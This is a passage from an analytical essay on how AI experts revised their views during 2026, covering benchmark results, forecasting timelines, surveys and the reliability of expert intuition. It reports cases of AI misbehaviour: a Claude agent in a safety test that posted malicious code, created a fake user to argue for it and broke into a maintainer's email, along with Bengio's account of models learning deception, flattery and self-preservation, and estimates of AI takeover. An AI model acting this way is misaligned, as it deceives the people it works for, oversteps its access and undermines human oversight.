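In March 2026, Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released a much harder test called ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve every game, but the best models scored under 1% at the time.

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

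| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, costing $48,090 | 98.4%, costing $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, costing $40,705 | 99.9%, costing $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, costing $26,098 | 98.6%, costing $17,332 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer moves, but the harness affected its score more than reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness.

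Many reports, including TNW's at first, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold rise from one OpenAI model to the next.

The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another because it treats them all alike. The adapter is arguably better for comparing a model with people, because human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. For extinction risk the higher score matters more, since anyone who deploys or misuses a model can build software around it, and the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model, from 30.2% to clearing every level. So some of the ability was already present in models that looked weak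 in the standard test, and a practitioner who judges AI by a model without such tools may underestimate it.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize did not agree, even though Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a set of abstract games. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games test only a small part of that. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

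When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet predicted that a leading model would max it out in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. In the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*, a commenter quoted his response to the launch, in which he said progress had been about twice as fast as he expected and would surprise many people. He also brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which doesn't give the new date.

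His forecast for ARC-AGI-3 was wrong in the opposite direction from the self-driving forecasts. Computer games, like mathematics problems, are easy to practise on.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan say they missed

On 14 September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay on that summer's agent incidents. In it, they also review their 2025 framework and list three mistakes.

The sceptics had concentrated on wide deployment, so they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company develops and tests a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are across fields, so they underestimated how quickly it could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity.

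AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged", so one dangerous skill can advance faster than the rest, although sceptics often cite this jaggedness as a reason for calm. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that cyberattacks have unusual properties that let agents carry them out without people, that agents might soon make such attacks widespread, and that the evidence already justifies urgent action.

Their policy views changed too. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a 2025 article by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that even recursive self-improvement would not break the gradual pattern, and that safety required no extraordinary steps such as pausing AI or banning open models. In September 2026, he and Kapoor agreed with AI safety researchers that new technical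 and policy measures against loss of control were urgent. They still don't ask for a pause, but they see standards for how AI companies organise themselves as an important way to pace development.

They say their continuity hypothesis, that AI's dangers grow gradually enough for society to notice and respond, has held up because the agents people caught in the summer of 2026 were still weak and clumsy. But that evidence also fits a slower kind of danger, in which developers train on the results and agents become harder to catch over the next few years.

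The third admission also fits poorly with the continuity claim. If AI's hacking ability grew faster than two careful observers of the field expected, its growth was not gradual enough for them to predict. They could correctly answer that society noticed before anything terrible happened.

### LeCun, Jordan and Marcus

LeCun still says that AI replays knowledge people already have, but he now makes an exception for mathematics and software. The exception for mathematics was hard to avoid. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra solved two of 68 open problems in a new benchmark, with computer-checked proofs, and nobody can replay the solution to an unsolved problem. LeCun made the remark in Seoul on 12 October, 박 reports, while arguing against calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to pace development, and he was as relaxed about the risk as before.

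ARC-AGI-3 challenges LeCun's view more than mathematics does. He says AI lacks the ability to understand its surroundings and predict what to do next in situations it never trained on. ARC Prize built its games to test much the same ability, and Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules that it used for planning. LeCun can reasonably reply that a game with a few objects and discrete turns is far simpler than a kitchen, where things slip, spill and break. But that reply narrows his claim to physical situations AI never trained on, and hacking, persuasion and AI research mostly fall outside it.

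Jordan has not publicly revised his views. In October he said that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that the argument for it fails step by step. Test scores can't refute an objection to a word, so he was consistent in ignoring them. However, evidence about how fast AI progresses does bear on his doubt about exponential growth.

Marcus was more divided in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of the launch. He called the model a genuine advance and found it "extraordinarily" vindicating that Astra built symbolic models, since he had argued for years that AI would need them. But he also expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, and early evidence supports him. Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and TNW reports that it did worse on banking support and on reasoning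 over long documents.

But Marcus added that, without knowing how the system works, he was less confident about what new risks might follow, and he doubted that the world was ready. A week later he rejected the idea of extinction by 2030. These statements are compatible because his main objection was that nobody has explained how a machine would kill everyone, and getting better at games doesn't show how one would.

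### Kokotajlo's date moved twice

People who expect disaster have also revised their dates, sometimes to later ones. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their dates for AGI later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), a post on LessWrong, tracks forecasters who have published several dates. Of those forecasters, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

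Sceptics who still cite Kokotajlo's longer timeline are out of date. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly in August 2026 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and a great deal in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%. The November update also puts the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

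The change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

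Their conclusion depends heavily on an estimate that METR treats as uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and the share due to AI is a guess. Lifland and colleagues' simple projections gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors. Two reversals in two years are another reason to give any single date from this group a wide margin.

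The LessWrong post mentions a rule that also applies to the sceptics. Forecasters who reason well should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. Suppose someone says AGI will arrive in 2035 but thinks there is an even chance that next year's models will persuade them to say 2031, and otherwise expects to stay at 2035. They should already say 2033, the average of the two. Being surprised once by fast progress is no fault, but someone who was surprised in the same direction by o3, the Olympiad medals and ARC-AGI-3 should ask whether their method is too slow, and change it before the next surprise.

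### What the forecasting panel changed

Individual statements are a poor guide to a whole field, but the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to its panel twice, in the summer of 2025 and between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9, and the rise of humans level 10.

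The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. But 74% of people stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

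The experts still considered level 8, electricity, the most likely outcome, and electricity is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor use for a normal technology. But the experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of 35%.

The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If so, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives the overall chance:

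| By the year | If AGI arrives this century | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median year, 2047. Both groups expect AGI about two decades later than Kokotajlo's team does, and much later than Chollet does. However, they answered four months before Astra, and one of their other forecasts already looked too low when the survey closed. They expected that by the end of 2026 the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability would take a person about three and a half hours. On 8 May 2026, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

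### Dates moved, and risk estimates mostly did not

| Who | What they revised | Stated view of extinction since |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | His date for AGI, from about ten years away to about five, and earlier again after Astra | Has published no estimate |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Their view of risks before release, of companies' precautions, and of how fast hacking skill can grow | Decline to give a probability |
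| LeCun | Excepts mathematics and software from his account of AI's weakness | Not worried |
| Marcus | Accepts Astra as a genuine advance and is less sure what risks follow | Rejects extinction by 2030 |
| Jordan | Nothing | Calls superintelligence science fiction |
| Kokotajlo | His date, later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 | Calls slowing down incredibly urgent |
| The forecasting panel | AI's expected impact by 2040, slightly upwards | Did not answer that question in this survey |

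None of the sceptics in the table has published a higher probability of extinction, mainly because they had never published a probability at all. Whether they should have become more worried depends on whether they thought extinction unlikely because AI was weak, because it could be controlled, or because killing everyone would be difficult.

A change in when dangerous AI is expected to arrive often justifies, by itself, only a small change in the estimated risk. Suppose dangerous AI carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year once it exists. If it arrives in 2030 instead of 2035, the total risk by 2100 rises from 6.3% to 6.8%, while the risk by 2040 doubles from 0.5% to 1%. Chollet's revision therefore matters a good deal for estimates of risk over the next 15 years but very little for estimates over the century, unless the extra five years would have made AI much safer.

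The change matters more for people who had doubted that AGI would arrive in time. After the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Together, these figures imply that they gave AGI at most about a 22% chance of arriving by 2070. The 2026 panel's experts give it about 60% by 2065. Combining that 60% with the superforecasters' conditional 1% raises their extinction estimate to about 0.6%. The same steps take the 2022 domain experts from 2% to 3.6%. This is a rough guide, because the groups contain different people and the two definitions of AGI differ, but it suggests that superforecasters could accept much earlier dates for AGI and more than double their extinction estimate, and the estimate would still be low.

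LeCun has less reason to revise his estimate. He is trying to build a more capable kind of AI himself, so better models don't give him a reason to raise it unless they also make him doubt that people can control AI. The same is true of Ng, who relies mainly on the argument that AI can be controlled.

Kapoor and Narayanan are the most open to the criticism that they should now rate the risk higher. Two of their three admissions concern how people control AI, and the third concerns how fast one dangerous ability grows, so all three point towards more risk. They offer no new reassurance in return, since the continuity claim was already part of their view in 2025. If they had started with a probability, they should have raised it. They did make their proposals more urgent, which is a real revision, but nobody can compare it with another forecaster's.

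## Why does similar expertise lead others to high estimates?

The events of 2026 did not worry LeCun, but they alarmed other specialists of equal standing. People call him and his fellow Turing Award winners, Hinton and Bengio, the "godfathers" of AI. Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. If decades of building neural networks were enough to show that extinction is very unlikely, Hinton and Bengio should have reached that conclusion too.

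### What Hinton, Bengio and Christiano cite

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity within decades. He called it "not grounded on science" and said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk without predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The bus comparison shows why a 10% risk would matter, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 10%. Huang is right that no measurement supports Hinton's number, but none supports a number near zero either.

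Hinton gave his reasons in Toronto in November, at a lecture series named after him. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and his colleagues had always assumed smarter neural networks would be a good thing. He now thinks that being intelligent and wanting what people want are very different. He compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and said nature has few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. Most of this argument does not require expertise in machine learning. Hinton's technical knowledge mainly adds the claim, which Jordan disputes, that copies of a network can pool what they learn.

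Bengio's case draws much more on how developers train models. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September 2026, starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Trial-and-error training then makes rewarded actions more likely, and the model keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. Some of those rewards depend on human approval, which a model can win through flattery or deception. Larger models that train for longer are better at finding actions that score well, including ones nobody intended.

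The last step is instrumental convergence. Staying in operation, gathering information and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a capable system may pursue them whatever its developers trained it to do. On this account, AI can seek control without the built-in desire to dominate that LeCun thinks it would need. Bengio presents all this as hypotheses, and uses words like "seek" as shorthand for a mechanism. If the hypotheses are right, misbehaviour will become more severe as models improve unless developers change how they train them. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, an essay for Time, he calls the recent cybersecurity incidents a preview of losing control.

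Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute and now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In Toronto, he and Hinton described the method as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting high ratings rather than for helping people. As an example, Christiano cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a fake user to argue that the change was reasonable and broke into the maintainer's email.

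Christiano told the Toronto audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later he told the podcaster Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies raced ahead without precautions (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These figures are consistent, because a steady risk of 21% a year compounds to about 50% over three years. He was reacting partly to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings on the pace of progress (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

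None of these is an extinction estimate. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he also describes a takeover that people survive. If he gave extinction a one in five chance after a takeover, his 50% chance of takeover would imply a 10% chance of extinction by that route.

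Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them (also reported in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If *p* is the chance that AI kills a listener, the chance of dying from cancer falls to (1 − *p*)/4, so AI is the more likely cause only if *p* is above 20%. Taken literally, his statement therefore implies that a typical listener had more than a 20% chance of dying from AI.

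### Products and frontier models

Jordan attributes the disagreement to differences in practical experience. In the interview with Cerf, he criticized Hinton for never having founded a company serving real users. This is close to true, because the small company that Hinton and two students sold to Google in 2013 had no product. But Hinton then worked at Google, which serves billions of people.

Christiano is a harder case for Jordan, because companies used a method he helped invent to turn language models into products with hundreds of millions of users. Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells AI to businesses around the world, and *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) lists him among those who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Jordan's test would also disqualify academics who are calm about AI risk but have never founded a company.

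A better version of Jordan's idea is that people in different jobs see different evidence. Suppose three successive models fail 30%, 10% and 3% of the same tasks. An engineer who runs a product on the third model still deals with three failures in every hundred tasks, and knows how strange they are. A researcher who trained all three has seen the failure rate fall tenfold. Both describe the same systems accurately, but the engineer will tend to expect brittleness to last, and the researcher to expect it to go away.

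Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley researcher who commissioned the forecasts of AI's mathematical ability, has described a related split between engineering and philosophical approaches. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems, while the philosophical approach involves reasoning about very advanced systems and accepting thought experiments that seem implausible given today's models. Hinton's five-year-old example fits the philosophical approach, and Jordan's complaints about bad practice fit the engineering one.

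These differences plausibly explain some of the disagreement about dates, but they explain less of the disagreement about extinction. LeCun ran AI research at Meta, which trained very large language models, yet he is calm about extinction. Karpathy spent five years struggling to make a product reliable, yet he expects people to lose control of AI gradually. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers in industry gave the same median estimate as academics.

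### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Another explanation is that many practitioners have never studied the case for worry. Severin Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who answered rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

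| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
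| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The last three columns give each group's average answer. The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch a system off. People in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives of its own. People quote the 77% in the first row (78% in Field's abstract) as a sign of consensus, but 43% of respondents called the risks overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are compatible, since someone can want colleagues to think about a danger and still believe that others exaggerate it.

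Field's best-known finding is that only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bengio's last step, well or fairly well. His abstract mistakenly describes this as the share who had "heard of" the term, but some of the others had heard of it or knew a little about it. Still, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least worried people tended to know the least. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

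But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. A few safety researchers may have produced much of that correlation. The averages in their column are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were almost certainly seven of them, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. If those seven scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, that gap alone would give a correlation of about −0.15.

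The industry column has the same problem, since its averages are consistent with a group of 14 respondents. Industry researchers agreed closely with academics in the survey, which is weak further evidence against Jordan's explanation. Field acknowledges that the sample was small, that only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

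Even a strong correlation would not show that the worried side is right, because knowing a term isn't evidence that the idea behind it is correct. Most philosophers of religion believe in God and most other philosophers don't, probably because belief draws people to the subject. Worry may also draw people to alignment research. Some people may ignore a literature because its premises look implausible from outside, which can be a sensible use of time or a mistake.

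Field's survey included a small experiment that tested cause and effect more directly. He randomly gave each participant one of four texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction, then asked for their views again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance, and one short text is a weak treatment. Stronger evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration, where sceptics learned to summarise the other side's arguments well but hardly changed their estimates.

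LeCun has debated Bengio in public, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with their opponents, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain their skepticism. It may explain why an average conference author has not thought much about extinction.

### Interests and friends

Each side accuses the other of having a self-interested motive for its view, and each is partly right. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors think language models are a dead end and loses if governments slow AI down. Ng runs AI Fund, which starts AI companies, and joined Amazon's board in 2024. Jordan holds a research chair in Paris on AI as an economic phenomenon, a subject that gets more attention when people focus less on superintelligence.

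Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI and has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). More broadly, safety researchers' careers depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

The AI companies' motives are the hardest to judge. Jordan told Cerf that talk of saving humanity gives companies an excuse to offer shareholders when they miss their targets, and that young researchers who resign in protest already have their stock options. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 while its chief executive was warning about catastrophe, and investors bought them eagerly. Such warnings may work as advertising because they imply that the product is powerful, or investors may have ignored them. Kennedy quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky's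 view that people saw a chance to make money but were also very nervous, which fits both explanations.

A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in making it, even if it is true. If an expert with nothing at stake says "the risk is serious" 80% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it isn't, hearing this should multiply a listener's odds by 4, moving them from 50% to 80%. Now suppose half the experts in a group would say it whether or not it was true, and the rest are like the first expert. Members of the group then say it 90% of the time when the risk is serious and 60% of the time when it isn't, so hearing it from one of them should multiply the listener's odds by only 1.5, moving them from 50% to 60%.

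When a member of this group says the risk is small, the statement keeps its full weight, because only the members without a bias say so. The same is true when people who benefit from public calm say the risk is large. Statements against a speaker's interest therefore deserve extra attention. Gibbs reports that when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. LeCun called language models "not controllable" in 2024, when his employer, Meta, was releasing them.

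Social circles also affect the views of both sides. Jordan says talk of superintelligence is common among young people at Silicon Valley's AI companies, and compares their gatherings to Parisian cafés in the 1920s. Many experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had links to effective altruism. Among those who judge extinction unlikely, Ng was Jordan's doctoral student, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

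LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto, and Bengio was one with Jordan at MIT. Each now disagrees with his former mentor about extinction, LeCun siding with Jordan and Bengio with Hinton, so loyalty to a teacher explains neither of their views.

Selection can also make a company's engineers seem less worried than the profession as a whole. Suppose 20 of 100 engineers at a company become alarmed and half of those resign, as Coxon did in 2026. The share of remaining engineers who are alarmed falls from 20% to 11%, although nobody has become less worried. The ten who left may join safety organisations, whose staff will then seem unusually worried.

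### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Motives and reading habits explain some of the disagreement without showing who is right. Another question is whether anyone could have learned to judge extinction risk from experience. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out when people should trust a professional's intuition. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting faulty judgements and Klein had studied firefighters who made excellent ones, but they mostly agreed.

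Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition. An experienced nurse can tell that a newborn is developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests show it, because she has seen many sick infants and the early signs are real. Two conditions must hold:

- The environment must be regular enough that visible cues go with particular outcomes.
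- The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

Nurses and chess players can meet both conditions, but stock pickers cannot, because share prices already reflect any useful public information. Long-term political forecasting does not meet them either. The experts Philip Tetlock followed for years were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

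Confidence doesn't show that an intuition is correct, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same. Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are usually skilled at only some parts of their work. Auditors, for example, may be very good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. They explain that professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, which builds their confidence, while feedback on long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. The confidence then carries over to questions on which they have no skill. This explanation applies directly to engineers.

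Debugging meets both conditions almost perfectly. An engineer changes a line of code, runs the program and learns within minutes whether the guess was right, thousands of times a year. Product schedules meet them less well, because although it is clear whether a product has shipped, engineers get that feedback only once per project. An engineer's estimate for a product like the last three is worth taking seriously, but the self-driving forecasts show how estimates can go wrong for a new kind of product.

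Nobody meets the conditions for reliable expert intuition about human extinction. It has never happened, so no one can know which warning signs precede it, and nobody would be left to learn from the feedback. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters who have fought many fires but face one in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding. They have real experience, but with buildings that behave differently.

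| Kind of claim | Feedback | Weight the speaker's experience earns |
|---|---|---|
| This agent will fail at this task | Minutes to days | High |
| This product needs three more years | Once per project | Moderate for familiar products, low for new kinds |
| The next model will have this ability | Months | Moderate, and most for people who train such models |
| These safeguards will hold against today's agents | Weeks or months, if somebody looks | Moderate |
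| AI able to overpower people is decades away | Decades | Low |
| AI will, or will not, cause extinction | None | Almost none beyond the reasons given |

How much to trust each claim is a judgement, but the same standard applies to both sides. Christiano deserves considerable trust when he says that models learn to game human ratings, because he could repeatedly watch what a model did with a flawed reward. He deserves much less when he gives an AI takeover even odds. LeCun's long experience makes him worth hearing on what present networks do badly, but he cannot know from it how a system that nobody has built will behave.

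Kahneman and Klein noticed that weather forecasters, engineers and others who get clear feedback usually refuse to make judgements outside their competence. An engineer who says flatly that AI will never cause extinction is ignoring this useful habit, and so is a worried researcher who gives a precise figure for the risk, although Hinton has at least called such figures wild guesses.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, not to explicit arguments, which other people can check step by step. Bengio's account of training and the view that outside controls can contain agents both make predictions that researchers can test on the next models. Hinton's argument for superintelligence and Jordan's objections to it also have to be judged step by step, whatever either man's standing in the field.
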